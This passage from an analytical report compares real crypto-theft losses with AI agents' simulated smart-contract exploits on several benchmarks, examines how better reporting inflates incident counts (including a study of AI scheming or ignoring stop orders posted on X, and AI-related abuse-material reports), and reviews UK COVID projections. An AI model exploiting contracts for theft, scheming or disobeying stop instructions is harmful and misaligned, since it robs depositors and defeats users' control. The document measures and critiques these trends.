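Losses from crypto hacks appear to have been lower in November than in October, even with Binance left out of October's total. Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses* reports that the security company PeckShield estimated November's losses at $268.8 million across 64 large incidents, compared with roughly $180 million in October without Binance. But about $133 million of November's total was stolen from a French bank's own account, not from a crypto business, though the thieves may have converted it into cryptocurrency afterwards. Without that theft, November's losses were about $136 million.

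Gross losses also overstate what thieves keep. Frances reports that CertiK's October figures include $3.03 billion that companies froze or recovered, mostly from the Binance theft, which leaves a net loss of about $3.47 billion for the month. In the first half of the year, only about 9 per cent of the stolen money was frozen or returned. Switching from gross to net losses could therefore hide almost a full doubling. The simulations count only gross takings, since nobody in them tries to recover the money.

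The Binance thieves used AI, but not in the way that SCONE-bench measures. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they infected an employee's computer with malware during a fake recruitment process. They then used stolen credentials and one of Binance's AI tools to reach the systems that control its wallets. *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026) reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group and that North Korea denies the accusation.

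### Losses from smart contracts alone

The fairest comparison with simulated theft uses only smart contract exploits. The security company Hacken recorded losses of $86.2 million from 28 of them in the first quarter of 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026). Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security and Compliance Report* (2026) gives $87.7 million from 44 exploits for the second quarter. The number of exploits rose by 57 per cent but total losses rose by only 2 per cent, so the average loss per exploit fell by about a third.

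A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, exploits had cost $263.1 million, three times as much. Most of that was probably a single theft of $223 million from Cetus, a decentralised exchange. Without that theft and the $18.4 million theft from Rhea Finance in 2026, losses rise from about $40 million to $69 million instead of falling. The doubling time would be 15 months, but the remaining 2025 total is so small that one more medium-sized theft could change the result.

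Even if AI agents had stolen as much in reality as in simulation, the thefts would hardly have been noticeable in total losses at first. The $4.6 million that models took in simulation in 2025 is only 3 per cent of the $151.6 million that CertiK attributes to code flaws in the first half of 2026, and a single theft can double such a total. Even the $35 million that Claude Mythos Preview took in simulation would have added only 23 per cent.

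After April, however, growth at the faster rate should have been obvious. Doubling $35 million every 0.7 months gives about $11 billion by the end of September, nearly nine times CertiK's third-quarter total for thefts of every kind. Doubling it every 1.3 months gives about $770 million. The comparison is rough, because simulated takings are not quarterly totals, but it is enough to show that real theft did not grow at the faster rate. The slower rate is harder to rule out from totals alone. Hacken names smart contracts among the main causes of the $1.18 billion it recorded in the third quarter, so losses from code may have risen sharply since June.

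### Do the test results carry over?

One possible reason for the gap is that AI agents are worse at robbing unfamiliar contracts than SCONE-bench suggests. Results from other tests range from no successes to tens of millions of dollars.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 flaws from 40 audits, which are expert reviews of a contract's code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on the tasks that required an attack, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released six months earlier. OpenAI warns that the attacks ran on a blank local blockchain rather than a copy of a real one, and that widely used contracts have often had closer scrutiny than those in the test.

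OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits, also objected that most of the audit reports were public before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Its researchers checked some of the newer entries and concluded that at least four flaws rated as severe could not be exploited.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran the benchmark with more models and settings in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. GPT-5.3-Codex now scored between 41 and 50 per cent on the attack tasks, depending on the reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 16.7 per cent at a medium one. Those two scores differ by 1.2 doublings, slightly more than the gain OpenAI measured between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of that difference may be chance, since most of the results come from a single run.

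Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, so that no model could have memorised them. Five agents each tried to reproduce all 22, and none made a profit on any of them. The agents often spent their time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failures. Yet in a separate detection test, the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents it was graded on.

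The 110 failures are not independent, because a contract that is too hard for one agent will often be too hard for the others. But even if each contract counts only once, no successes in 22 attempts makes a true success rate above 13 per cent unlikely. Claude Opus 4.5 had stolen funds from 13 of 20 contracts in SCONE-bench, and most of the agents that failed here used newer models.

*CyberChainBench*'s results were much more alarming. Its best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated attacks on 200 contracts and averaged 43.7 per cent of the reference profit. Claude Opus 4.6, which made no profit in the test by Peng and colleagues, averaged 37.4 per cent. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

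| | SCONE-bench, 2025 trend | Peng and colleagues, real incidents | *CyberChainBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Contracts | 34 robbed after 1 March 2025 | 22 robbed after mid-February 2026 | 200, from thefts in 2020–2026 |
| Information given | Source code and balances | No hints about the flaw | Type of flaw and where it is |
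| Tools | Programming tools and a copy of the blockchain | Blockchain queries and software to test attacks | The same, plus a tool that calculates profit |
| Time | 60 minutes, best of eight attempts | 6 hours | 30 minutes, best result counts |
| Outcome | 19 of 34 robbed by at least one model | None robbed | 43.7% of reference profit |

The hints in *CyberChainBench* probably matter most. The benchmark gives agents the type of flaw in each contract and the function that contains it, so as to measure skill at attacking separately from skill at finding flaws. SCONE-bench gives no such hints. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which human hints raised an agent's attack score from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent.

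Access to the models differed too. *CyberChainBench* tested them under special programmes that switched off safety filters where possible, while Peng and colleagues used an ordinary commercial service. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

*CyberChainBench* treats its 86 thefts from 2025 onwards as later than every model's knowledge cutoff. But the benchmark includes Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose cutoffs OpenZeppelin gives as May 2025 and August 2025, so some of the 86 thefts could have been in training data. The average score of Opus 4.7 fell only from 44.9 per cent on older thefts to 38.8 per cent on newer ones, but the effect of memory may be larger than this drop suggests.

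The headline total of $57.4 million is also a poor measure of progress because, as in SCONE-bench, a few rich contracts dominate it. GPT-5.4 averaged 43.3 per cent of the reference profit, almost the same as GPT-5.5, but took only $25.3 million. Across all the benchmark's contracts, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million.

The complete failure that Peng and colleagues found was among models available in early March 2026. By May, Mythos Preview had robbed all 12 of the 2026 contracts in the SCONE-bench update. The models' lack of skill may help explain why real losses stayed low early in the year, but it is a poor explanation for the months since.

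### From capability to loss

Before a capable model causes a real loss, an attacker has to gain access to it, choose a contract worth robbing, and exploit that contract before rivals do, defenders secure it, or worried depositors withdraw their money. Some of these steps only delay the loss, while others limit its size.

Restricting access to the best models delays attackers. OpenAI says it uses safety training, automated monitoring and trusted access for advanced capabilities. But attackers can also download open-weight models, which anyone can run. In *CyberChainBench*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at a cost of $0.37 per contract, while Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million at $4.45 per contract. DeepSeek's average score was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was only a few months old. The delay therefore seems to be a matter of months, at least for an attacker who already knows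 where the flaw is.

There is some evidence that thieves already use AI, but not of how much it helps them. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that, according to TRM Labs, the April attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design their attacks. Hacken found no forensic proof that AI had enabled any exploit of a contract or DeFi service in the second quarter. These statements are compatible because TRM Labs was judging which methods were likely, while Hacken required forensic proof. A blockchain records the transactions in a theft but not who or what planned them, so the lack of proof is weak evidence that AI played no part.

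The need to choose targets slows growth in the dollars stolen more than growth in the number of incidents. The cost of searching contracts with no vulnerabilities reduced GPT-5's profit in the 2025 scan to only $218. As searches get cheaper, they should first expose many small, neglected contracts, and the theft data fit that pattern. CertiK reports that a growing share of code exploits hit contracts more than a year old.

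According to Hacken, when a DeFi service moves to a new version, its earlier contracts usually keep running and may still hold deposits, but audits and monitoring cover only the new ones. In the second quarter, thieves took $4 million from Aztec's old contracts, $2.1 million from Thetanuts' and $1.34 million from Raydium's. Such contracts would be worth searching for automatically, but losses from them can't keep doubling for long.

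Competition between thieves limits real losses, because only the first thief to rob a contract gets the money. In a simulation, every model starts with full contracts, so ten models can each take the same $35 million. More attackers or better models would add to real losses only if they could rob contracts that nobody could rob before. Competition may also make thefts happen sooner, since a thief who waits for a contract to fill up could lose the money to someone else. There is little direct evidence, mainly the flaw from the 2025 scan that a real attacker also found within days.

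Defenders who use the same models can prevent a loss if they find the flaw first. In the first half of 2026, the bug-reporting platform Immunefi paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid flaws, roughly $16,000 each, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). These payments are small compared with the sums at risk, but nobody knows how many of the flaws thieves would have found, or how many of the researchers used AI. Current agents may suit defenders better in one respect, since those that Peng and colleagues tested were good at spotting flaws in real contracts but useless at exploiting them, and a warning alone can be enough to protect a contract.

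Repair is the weak point in defending contracts. The best patching score that *CyberChainBench* highlights is 23.4 per cent, about half the best attack score, even though agents received more information for patching. Only 153 of its 541 contracts were designed to let the owner replace the code. The owners of the others could pause the contract, if it allowed that, or ask depositors to withdraw. Better defence therefore slows losses much more in upgradeable contracts than in old ones that nobody can change.

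Depositors can limit their losses by moving their money, but they tend to do so after a theft. Bloomberg reports that the April attacks led investors to abandon one major platform. SCONE-bench and *CyberChainBench* can't account for these withdrawals, because the deposits are still in the contracts they copy. If thefts became much more frequent, depositors would probably withdraw their money sooner, and the simulated losses would overstate the real ones by more.

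The money in DeFi may already be safer than it was. Protos cites an estimate by Pigi Finance, based on five years of hacks, that protocol exploits take 3.37 per cent of DeFi assets a year. CertiK attributes $151.6 million of losses in half a year to code flaws, which is an annual rate of about 0.3 per cent of the $100 billion in DeFi. The two calculations may count different thefts, so the tenfold gap is only suggestive. It also doesn't show whether money moved to better contracts or the existing contracts improved.

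### Has an AI-driven wave arrived?

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, argues that the feared wave of large hacks has not come. Immunefi's figures partly support this view. The Block reports that DeFi losses were 74 per cent lower in 2025 than at their 2022 peak, a fall Immunefi attributes to bug rewards, audits and a growing number of researchers. But by the same figures, losses rose by 27 per cent between 2024 and 2025, from $534 million to $680 million.

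TRM Labs, CertiK and the founder of OpenZeppelin argue that lower total losses do not mean greater safety. TRM Labs says losses fell in the first half of 2026 because there was no other theft on the scale of Bybit, and that the conditions behind the record losses of 2025 remained. The Binance theft four months later supported this view.

Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Dragonfly invests in the industry and benefits if investors think it is safe. CertiK and OpenZeppelin sell audits, and TRM Labs sells analytics and help after thefts, so all three benefit from concern about hacking. Immunefi's business depends on the belief that its rewards work. The EVMbench re-evaluation, which concludes that AI cannot replace human auditors, has one author who works at the security company BlockSec and another who was an intern there. These interests may influence which comparison each side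 chooses, though they don't make the figures false. For example, CertiK adjusted only its 2025 figure, by removing the Bybit theft.

Qureshi's claim no longer holds for crypto theft in general. Frances counted five thefts above $290 million in 2026 by the end of October, compared with one in 2025. The claim holds up better for the kind of theft that SCONE-bench simulates. The thieves got into Binance, Bitget and Drift through staff, credentials or internal systems, and took KelpDAO's money by compromising the infrastructure that approved its transfers between blockchains. The Liquid Network theft comes closest to the simulations because it exploited a flaw in code, but the flaw was in the network's own software rather than in a smart contract. The person responsible, who claimed to be a security researcher, returned about $285 million of the $319 million.

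The best evidence for an AI-driven wave is the growing number of small thefts. The security company Blockaid recorded 18 incidents in January 2026 and 57 in June, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026), and nearly four in five of the half-year's attacks targeted code. The number of incidents doubled every three months, which is much closer to the simulated pace than anything in the dollar figures. Apart from the four largest thefts, more than 200 attacks took about $358 million in six months, as Unchained (2026) reports, or about $1.7 million each. Thieves using AI agents could produce this pattern, but so could security companies getting better at noticing small thefts.

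## When recorded incidents rise quickly, how much of the rise is better counting?

Better counting can explain anything from a small part of a rise to nearly all of it. In the United States, AI-related reports of child sexual exploitation rose 22-fold between 2024 and 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

An event enters a record only if someone notices it, recognises it as the kind of event that belongs there, and reports it. This gives

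recorded events = real events × reporting rate

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition, so the growth rates add up:

1/T(recorded) = 1/T(real) + 1/T(reporting)

The reciprocals of the doubling times for real events and the reporting rate add up to the reciprocal of the doubling time for recorded incidents. If real events and the reporting rate each double in 12 months, the number of recorded incidents doubles in 6, because 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Blockaid's monthly count of crypto exploits doubled every three months in early 2026. If its reporting rate doubled every six months, real exploits also doubled every six months, because 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

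The share of incidents that get reported, however low, affects the doubling time only if it changes. A rising share makes recorded incidents double faster, but only for a while, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. If the share starts at 5 per cent, better reporting can add at most 4.3 doublings to the recorded count.

The 5 per cent comes from *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* (Read, Bridgen and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the share of infections that the authorities in Wuhan detected between 1 and 22 January 2020. Confirmed cases in China rose from 41 on 14 January to 1,975 on 25 January, doubling every 2.0 days. The researchers warned that changes in reporting could make such doubling times too short. If the share of infections detected had doubled over those 11 days, infections themselves would have doubled every 2.4 days. Cases then grew even faster than the researchers'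 model predicted, and they couldn't tell whether the virus was spreading faster or doctors were detecting a larger share of infections.

### Four answers for one half-year

Security companies disagree about how quickly crypto attacks increased, even for the same six months.

| Company | Earlier count | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockaid | About 62 in all of 2025 | 212 | 3.4 times the full year |
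| TRM Labs | 83 in the first half of 2025 | 207 | 2.5 times |
| CertiK, without phishing | 213 in the first half of 2025 | 281 | 1.3 times |
| CertiK, all incidents | 345 in the first half of 2025 | 344 | None |

CertiK counts phishing, in which thieves trick people into handing over access or funds. Phishing cases fell from 132 to 63, which cancelled out a rise in all other incidents.

Blockaid's figure of 62 incidents for 2025 is calculated from its 3.4-fold comparison. According to The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026), the company's chief executive applied that comparison to "high-threshold exploits", so the figure is right only if all 212 incidents are high-threshold exploits. A total of 62 would mean that Blockaid recorded fewer attacks in all of 2025 than TRM Labs did in six months, although the two companies' counts for early 2026 are almost equal.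 If TRM Labs recorded about as many attacks in the second half of 2025 as in the first, Blockaid's count rose from 38 per cent of TRM Labs' in 2025 to 102 per cent in early 2026. That change in relative coverage would account for about half the growth in Blockaid's series, measured in doublings.

TRM Labs' count also changes over time. The company first counted 75 hacks in early 2025 (Batycka, *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits*) and later raised the figure to 83. Comparing the revised count for 2025 with the first count for 2026 makes growth look too slow. With first counts for both years, the rise is 2.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold. But Global Ledger, a blockchain analytics company, found that victims disclosed hacks much faster in the first half of 2026, so the first count for 2026 is probably more complete than the first count for 2025 was. The rise by TRM Labs' definition is therefore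 probably between 2.5-fold and 2.8-fold.

The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites Immunefi for 207 hacks and losses of $972 million. These are exactly TRM Labs' figures, which suggests that both come from the same data and aren't independent support for each other. An earlier Immunefi report had counted 97 attacks in all of 2025, according to Coinlive. Most of the roughly fourfold rise in the rate of attacks between the two Immunefi figures could come from switching datasets.

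Whether the first half of 2026 set a record for the number of attacks depends on who counts. TRM Labs and Blockaid both say it did. But CryptoRank reports that SlowMist, a security company, counted 223 incidents in the first half of 2024, more than either TRM Labs or Blockaid found in the first half of 2026.

### Scheming reported on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tried more carefully to separate real growth in incidents from growing attention to them. They searched X for posts in which users showed an AI system scheming (covertly pursuing goals its users or developers didn't intend) or doing something related, such as ignoring an order to stop.

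The dataset began as 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, each with an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. On a sample of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

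Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, or a doubling every 1.7 months. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Dividing incidents by the number of posts that passed the first screening leaves a 2.9-fold rise and a doubling time of 2.6 months. By this measure, attention explains about a third of the growth.

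The correction could be too large, because dividing by posts removes some real growth when real incidents cause people to post. It could also be too small, because a claim without evidence scores only 2, and the count would rise if users just learned to attach better screenshots. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counted, and many of these might have missed the threshold with slightly weaker evidence.

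Wider use of AI agents is another possible cause of the rise. The number of real incidents equals the number of uses times the incidents per use, so the growth rates of these two factors also add. Growth in use matters for a forecast of total harm, but it doesn't mean that models are becoming more deceptive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not separate growth in use from growth in incidents per use because they didn't know how many interactions took place without an incident.

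The rapid growth did not last. The centre's observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). July's count is 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 in the last month of the original study. June was a low month, since the year's total of 1,664 by late August implies an average of at least 200 a month. News coverage presented the change from June to July as a near-doubling, and the OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

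If incidents had kept doubling every 1.7 months, there would have been about 2,100 in July. This comparison is rough because the observatory may have changed its methods since March. The observatory also still relies on posts on X, and most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, as Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports.

### Databases built from news

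The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,700 entries at the end of October 2026. Software collects news articles, groups those about the same event and classifies each event as an incident if AI caused harm or a hazard if it plausibly could. The total includes both, so it counts Poland's purchase of military drones.

The monitor's labels can be inconsistent. On 30 October it classified the Binance theft as an AI incident because the thieves had used AI to launder the money. In another entry from the same day, it reported that AI had no part in the hack.

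The number of entries also depends on how journalists group events into stories. A single entry, *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector*, covers a year of thefts worth more than $1.1 billion. News about incident counts can also be logged as an incident. The monitor logged the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues in March as *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and logged the observatory's July count in August.

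The OECD notes that AI incidents in this monitor seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the trend reverses after a simple adjustment for how much attention AI gets. The falling share doesn't prove that AI became safer, because news about AI products and investment may have grown faster than news about harm.

The AI Incident Database has different problems because it relies on human editors. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading the clusters among them as measures of how often harm occurred. Atherton, who edits the roundup, found a large group of Kosovo cases by noticing reports of manipulated videos around the country's election and then working backwards through the local press. Of the first 122 incidents on the list, only 41 have dates within the three months, and one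 dates from 2020.

Plotting incidents by the date they happened instead of the date they were added would remove this distortion, but it would always undercount the latest months because editors wouldn't have added many of those incidents yet. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify incidents in the same database, so a similar trend there would not be independent confirmation.

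### One checkbox and 1.1 million reports

In the United States, technology companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is equivalent to doubling every 2.7 months.

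At least 78 per cent of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon filed 380,000 of the reports after scanning the data it used to train AI models and finding matches with known images of real victims. Many of these matches were false because Amazon had set its matching threshold low. The reports were counted as AI-related because the reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies used for different things. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images, and the mistake became public only six months later, through a Bloomberg investigation.

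False matches and mislabelled reports require an extra term in the equation:

recorded events = real events × reporting rate + false reports

Unlike the reporting rate, false reports have no upper limit, so a record can keep growing even if nothing real does.

Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports in 2025. NCMEC's categories for the rest add up to about 330,000, nearly five times the 2024 total of 67,000. But Amazon's AI division also sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were among the 67,000, leaving out Amazon in both years gives a ninefold rise, or a doubling every 3.8 months. This still isn't a clean measure of AI-generated abuse, because 133,000 of those 330,000 reports don't explain how anyone used AI.

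The checkbox also misses many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000. If companies labelled everything that NCMEC's staff can recognise, their count would rise 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings, even if the number of images and videos stayed the same.

Legal changes can also raise the count. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that reports of online enticement rose by 158 per cent in a year and reports of child sex trafficking by 323 per cent. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, had required companies to report both for the first time. NCMEC says the new trafficking figures are starting to give a more realistic picture of a crime that had long existed.

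### From 13 videos to 3,440

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose own analysts assess suspected abuse material, reported in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) that photorealistic AI videos rose 26,362 per cent, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Six months earlier, The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025) had cited IWF figures of 2 videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. The half-year figures show a 643-fold rise, compared with 265-fold for the full years.

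With so few videos in the starting period, each one has a large effect. A third video in early 2024 would have reduced the 643-fold rise to 429-fold. If events occur independently, the standard error of the logarithm of a ratio between two counts, a and b, is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b)

Almost all of the uncertainty in the size of the increase comes from the smaller count. For the full-year counts of 13 and 3,440 videos, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 150-fold to 460-fold. For the half-year counts of 2 and 1,286, it runs from about 160-fold to 2,600-fold, though the approximation is poor for a count as low as 2. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show if videos appear online in batches. The corresponding doubling times vary much less, from 1.4 to 1.7 months for the full years and from 1.1 to 1.6 months for the half-years.

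Subtracting the half-year figures from the annual ones shows when the growth happened.

| Period | AI videos found | Compared with the previous half-year |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 2 | |
| July to December 2024 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| January to June 2025 | 1,286 | 117 times |
| July to December 2025 | 2,154 | 1.7 times |

Almost all of the increase came in one jump, and by the end of 2025 the count was doubling about every eight months. The annual comparison gives a doubling time of 1.5 months, which is a poor guide to the pace at the start of 2026.

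The rise in AI videos is too large to be chance, and the IWF does not appear to have suddenly found far more material of every kind. Its confirmed reports rose by only 7 per cent, from 291,730 to 312,030, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). If better detection explained the whole rise, the IWF must have found fewer than one in 265 of the AI videos in 2024. Most of the rise is therefore probably real, although analysts may also have searched more often in places where people share such videos.

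The rise is much smaller when images and videos are counted together. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14 per cent. If that total includes all the videos, the number of AI images fell by about a third. Some offenders may have switched from images to video, in which case the video count alone exaggerates the growth in the amount of AI-generated material, though not necessarily in its severity.

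### Separating real growth from reporting

The easiest way to correct for better counting is to find a comparison series that responds to changes in reporting but not to the harm itself, and to subtract its growth rate from that of the incidents. The IWF's total of confirmed reports is a fairly good comparison for AI videos because they made up only about 5 per cent of the criminal videos it assessed in 2025. Posts about scheming are a weaker comparison for scheming incidents because the incidents prompt some of the posts.

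Observers could examine the same number of randomly chosen posts or transactions each month and report the share that contain an incident. This would keep increased searching from inflating the count. AI companies could do the same with their own usage logs, which would also supply the missing number of uses. A random sample of public posts can't correct for people becoming more willing to post about incidents.

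If two organisations keep separate lists of incidents, the reporting rate can be estimated from how many incidents appear on both. Suppose 150 hacks appeared on both TRM Labs' list of 207 and Blockaid's list of 212. TRM Labs would have found 150 of Blockaid's 212, or 71 per cent. If its list covers other hacks equally well, the true total would be 207 / 0.71, or about 290. Repeating the calculation for 2025 would show whether the reporting rate had changed. The method tends to overestimate the reporting rate, because both companies are likely to notice the same large thefts and miss the same small ones.

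Definitions also need to stay the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored their whole five-month collection with one model and one set of rules, so a change in scoring cannot explain the growth within it. When a definition has to change, record keepers can apply both the old and new versions for a few months and measure the difference. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is working on a more detailed reporting system, but that the reports will be only as good as the information companies choose to give.

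The best check is to count an outcome that can be recorded without deciding whether AI was involved. For crypto theft, that could be the number of thefts above a fixed sum, such as $1 million, since large losses are hard to hide on a public blockchain. The typical hack is far smaller, so most of the recent increase could be in thefts that companies would once have missed. A count of large thefts would leave out much of the harm if AI mainly makes small thefts easier, but its doubling time would depend far less on how hard companies look.

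## How have earlier short-run extrapolations turned out?

Short-run extrapolations have been both too high and too low. A projection of coronavirus cases in Britain was almost three times too high after four weeks, while a forecast of AI time horizons for the end of 2026 looked too low within six weeks. In most of the cases below, the assumed growth rate was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The size of the resulting forecast error depended on how many doublings the forecaster projected.

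### Britain, 21 September 2020

On 21 September 2020 Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave a public briefing on rising coronavirus cases. A slide published by the UK government (2020) started from the 3,105 new cases reported on 15 September and showed that if the number doubled every seven days, it would reach about 49,000 on 13 October, after four doublings.

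Vallance and Whitty (2020) said in *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* that the slide was "not a prediction". Vallance called continued doubling "quite a big if" and said that 50,000 cases a day in mid-October would be expected to lead to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November.

On 13 October the UK recorded 17,234 new cases, according to ITV News' *Covid-19 cases rise by 17,234 and 143 people die* (2020). That is 5.6 times the number on 15 September, or a doubling every 11.3 days.

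The seven-day rate was at the fast end of the available estimates. *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures* (Edmunds, 2020) gave a doubling time of 7 to 8 days. The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had estimated growth of 2 to 7 per cent a day, which the fact-checking charity Full Fact converted to a doubling time of 10 to 35 days. The day after the briefing, the prime minister told Parliament that the doubling time could be between 7 and 20 days.

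| Doubling time | Where it came from | Cases on 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Briefing slide | 49,700 |
| 8 days | Slow end of Edmunds's range | 35,100 |
| 10 days | Fast end of SAGE's range | 21,600 |
| 20 days | Slow end of the prime minister's range | 8,200 |
| 35 days | Slow end of SAGE's range | 5,400 |
| 11.3 days | Recorded cases | 17,234 |

The recorded number was within SAGE's range, close to its fast end. The advisers had reasons to choose a shorter doubling time. SAGE's estimate described transmission over the previous few weeks, so it could have been out of date, and four days later the group raised it to 4 to 8 per cent a day. Data from an app that collected people's symptoms also suggested a doubling every week. But the slide showed only one curve, so viewers could not see that a doubling time three days longer would more than halve the result.

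### Recorded cases, infections and deaths

Commentators disagreed about whether the projection had proved accurate. Triggle, the BBC's health correspondent, wrote on 13 October that cases had not reached 50,000 a day. Oke, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *Tracking UK Covid-19 cases*, compared the projected curve with recorded cases and concluded that the projection "was not realised". At the end of the month, however, a news agency report in the Jersey Evening Post suggested that the warning had been accurate. Deaths had averaged 230 a day between 23 and 29 October, more than two weeks earlier than the scenario implied, and government scientists were confident that there were more than 50,000 infections a day.

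Surveys and models support that number of infections. On 12 October, a University of Cambridge research unit estimated 47,000 a day in England, with a range of 28,900 to 74,900, as The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which tested a random sample of households, estimated 35,200 a day for 10 to 16 October, according to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre. For the following week, ONS (2020) estimated 51,900 a day, with an interval of 38,500 to 79,200.

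These figures do not show that the projection was right, because the projection started from recorded cases. Vallance said at the briefing that about 6,000 people a day were catching the virus, roughly twice the recorded number. Four doublings from 6,000 gives 96,000. By mid-October infections had grown about sixfold on the ONS estimate, or eightfold on the Cambridge one, compared with sixteenfold on the slide. The comparison is rough, since the 6,000 was probably out of date by the briefing, but infections seem to have grown only a little faster than recorded cases.

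The deaths came early because there were more of them per recorded case than the scenario implied. It assumed one death a day for every 250 daily cases a month earlier. In late October there was one for every 75 daily cases recorded two weeks earlier, probably in large part because tests were missing more than half of all infections. The projection was therefore too high for cases and too low for deaths, so both critics and defenders could find support in it.

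### Can a warning be scored as a forecast?

Vallance said the challenge was to make sure the doubling time did not stay at seven days. Within days the government ordered pubs and restaurants in England to close at 10 p.m. If people change their behaviour because of a warning, cases won't reach the projected number, and the warning will have worked. Comparing 49,000 with 17,234 can't show whether this happened or the warning was exaggerated to begin with.

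The same defence could excuse any failed warning, so it helps to separate the growth rate Vallance reported from what would have happened without any restrictions, which nobody observed. He said that the epidemic was doubling roughly every seven days at the time, and new restrictions could not make that measurement false.

According to Full Fact, recorded cases were growing by 3 to 4 per cent a day on the day of the briefing, which means a doubling every 18 to 23 days. Hospital admissions in England were growing by 7 to 9 per cent a day, a doubling every 8 to 10 days. A shortage of tests held down the case count, and admissions reflect infections from a week or more earlier. Even so, both growth rates suggest that the seven-day doubling time was somewhat too short even before the new restrictions could have had any effect. Full Fact also said that the UK was unlikely to report 49,000 cases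 by 13 October even if infections doubled every seven days, because it would have needed many more tests.

Later surveys show how much a measured doubling time depends on the dates chosen. A large study in England tested people at home in separate rounds. Interim results from the October round gave a doubling time of 9 days, with an interval of 6 to 18. The UK government's *REACT-1* (2020) compared the whole of that round with the previous one, which had ended on 5 October, and found a doubling time of 24 days.

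Whether people treat a scenario as a forecast has also depended on what they were arguing, though the same standard should apply when a scenario overshoots and when someone else relies on it. Whitty later told the public Covid inquiry that scenarios were not meant to be predictions, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The same article quotes Heneghan, who had helped track the September curve against recorded cases, making much the same point about a different model. He and a co-author objected that the inquiry had used a scenario to put a precise number on the lives an earlier lockdown would have saved.

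### Wuhan, January 2020

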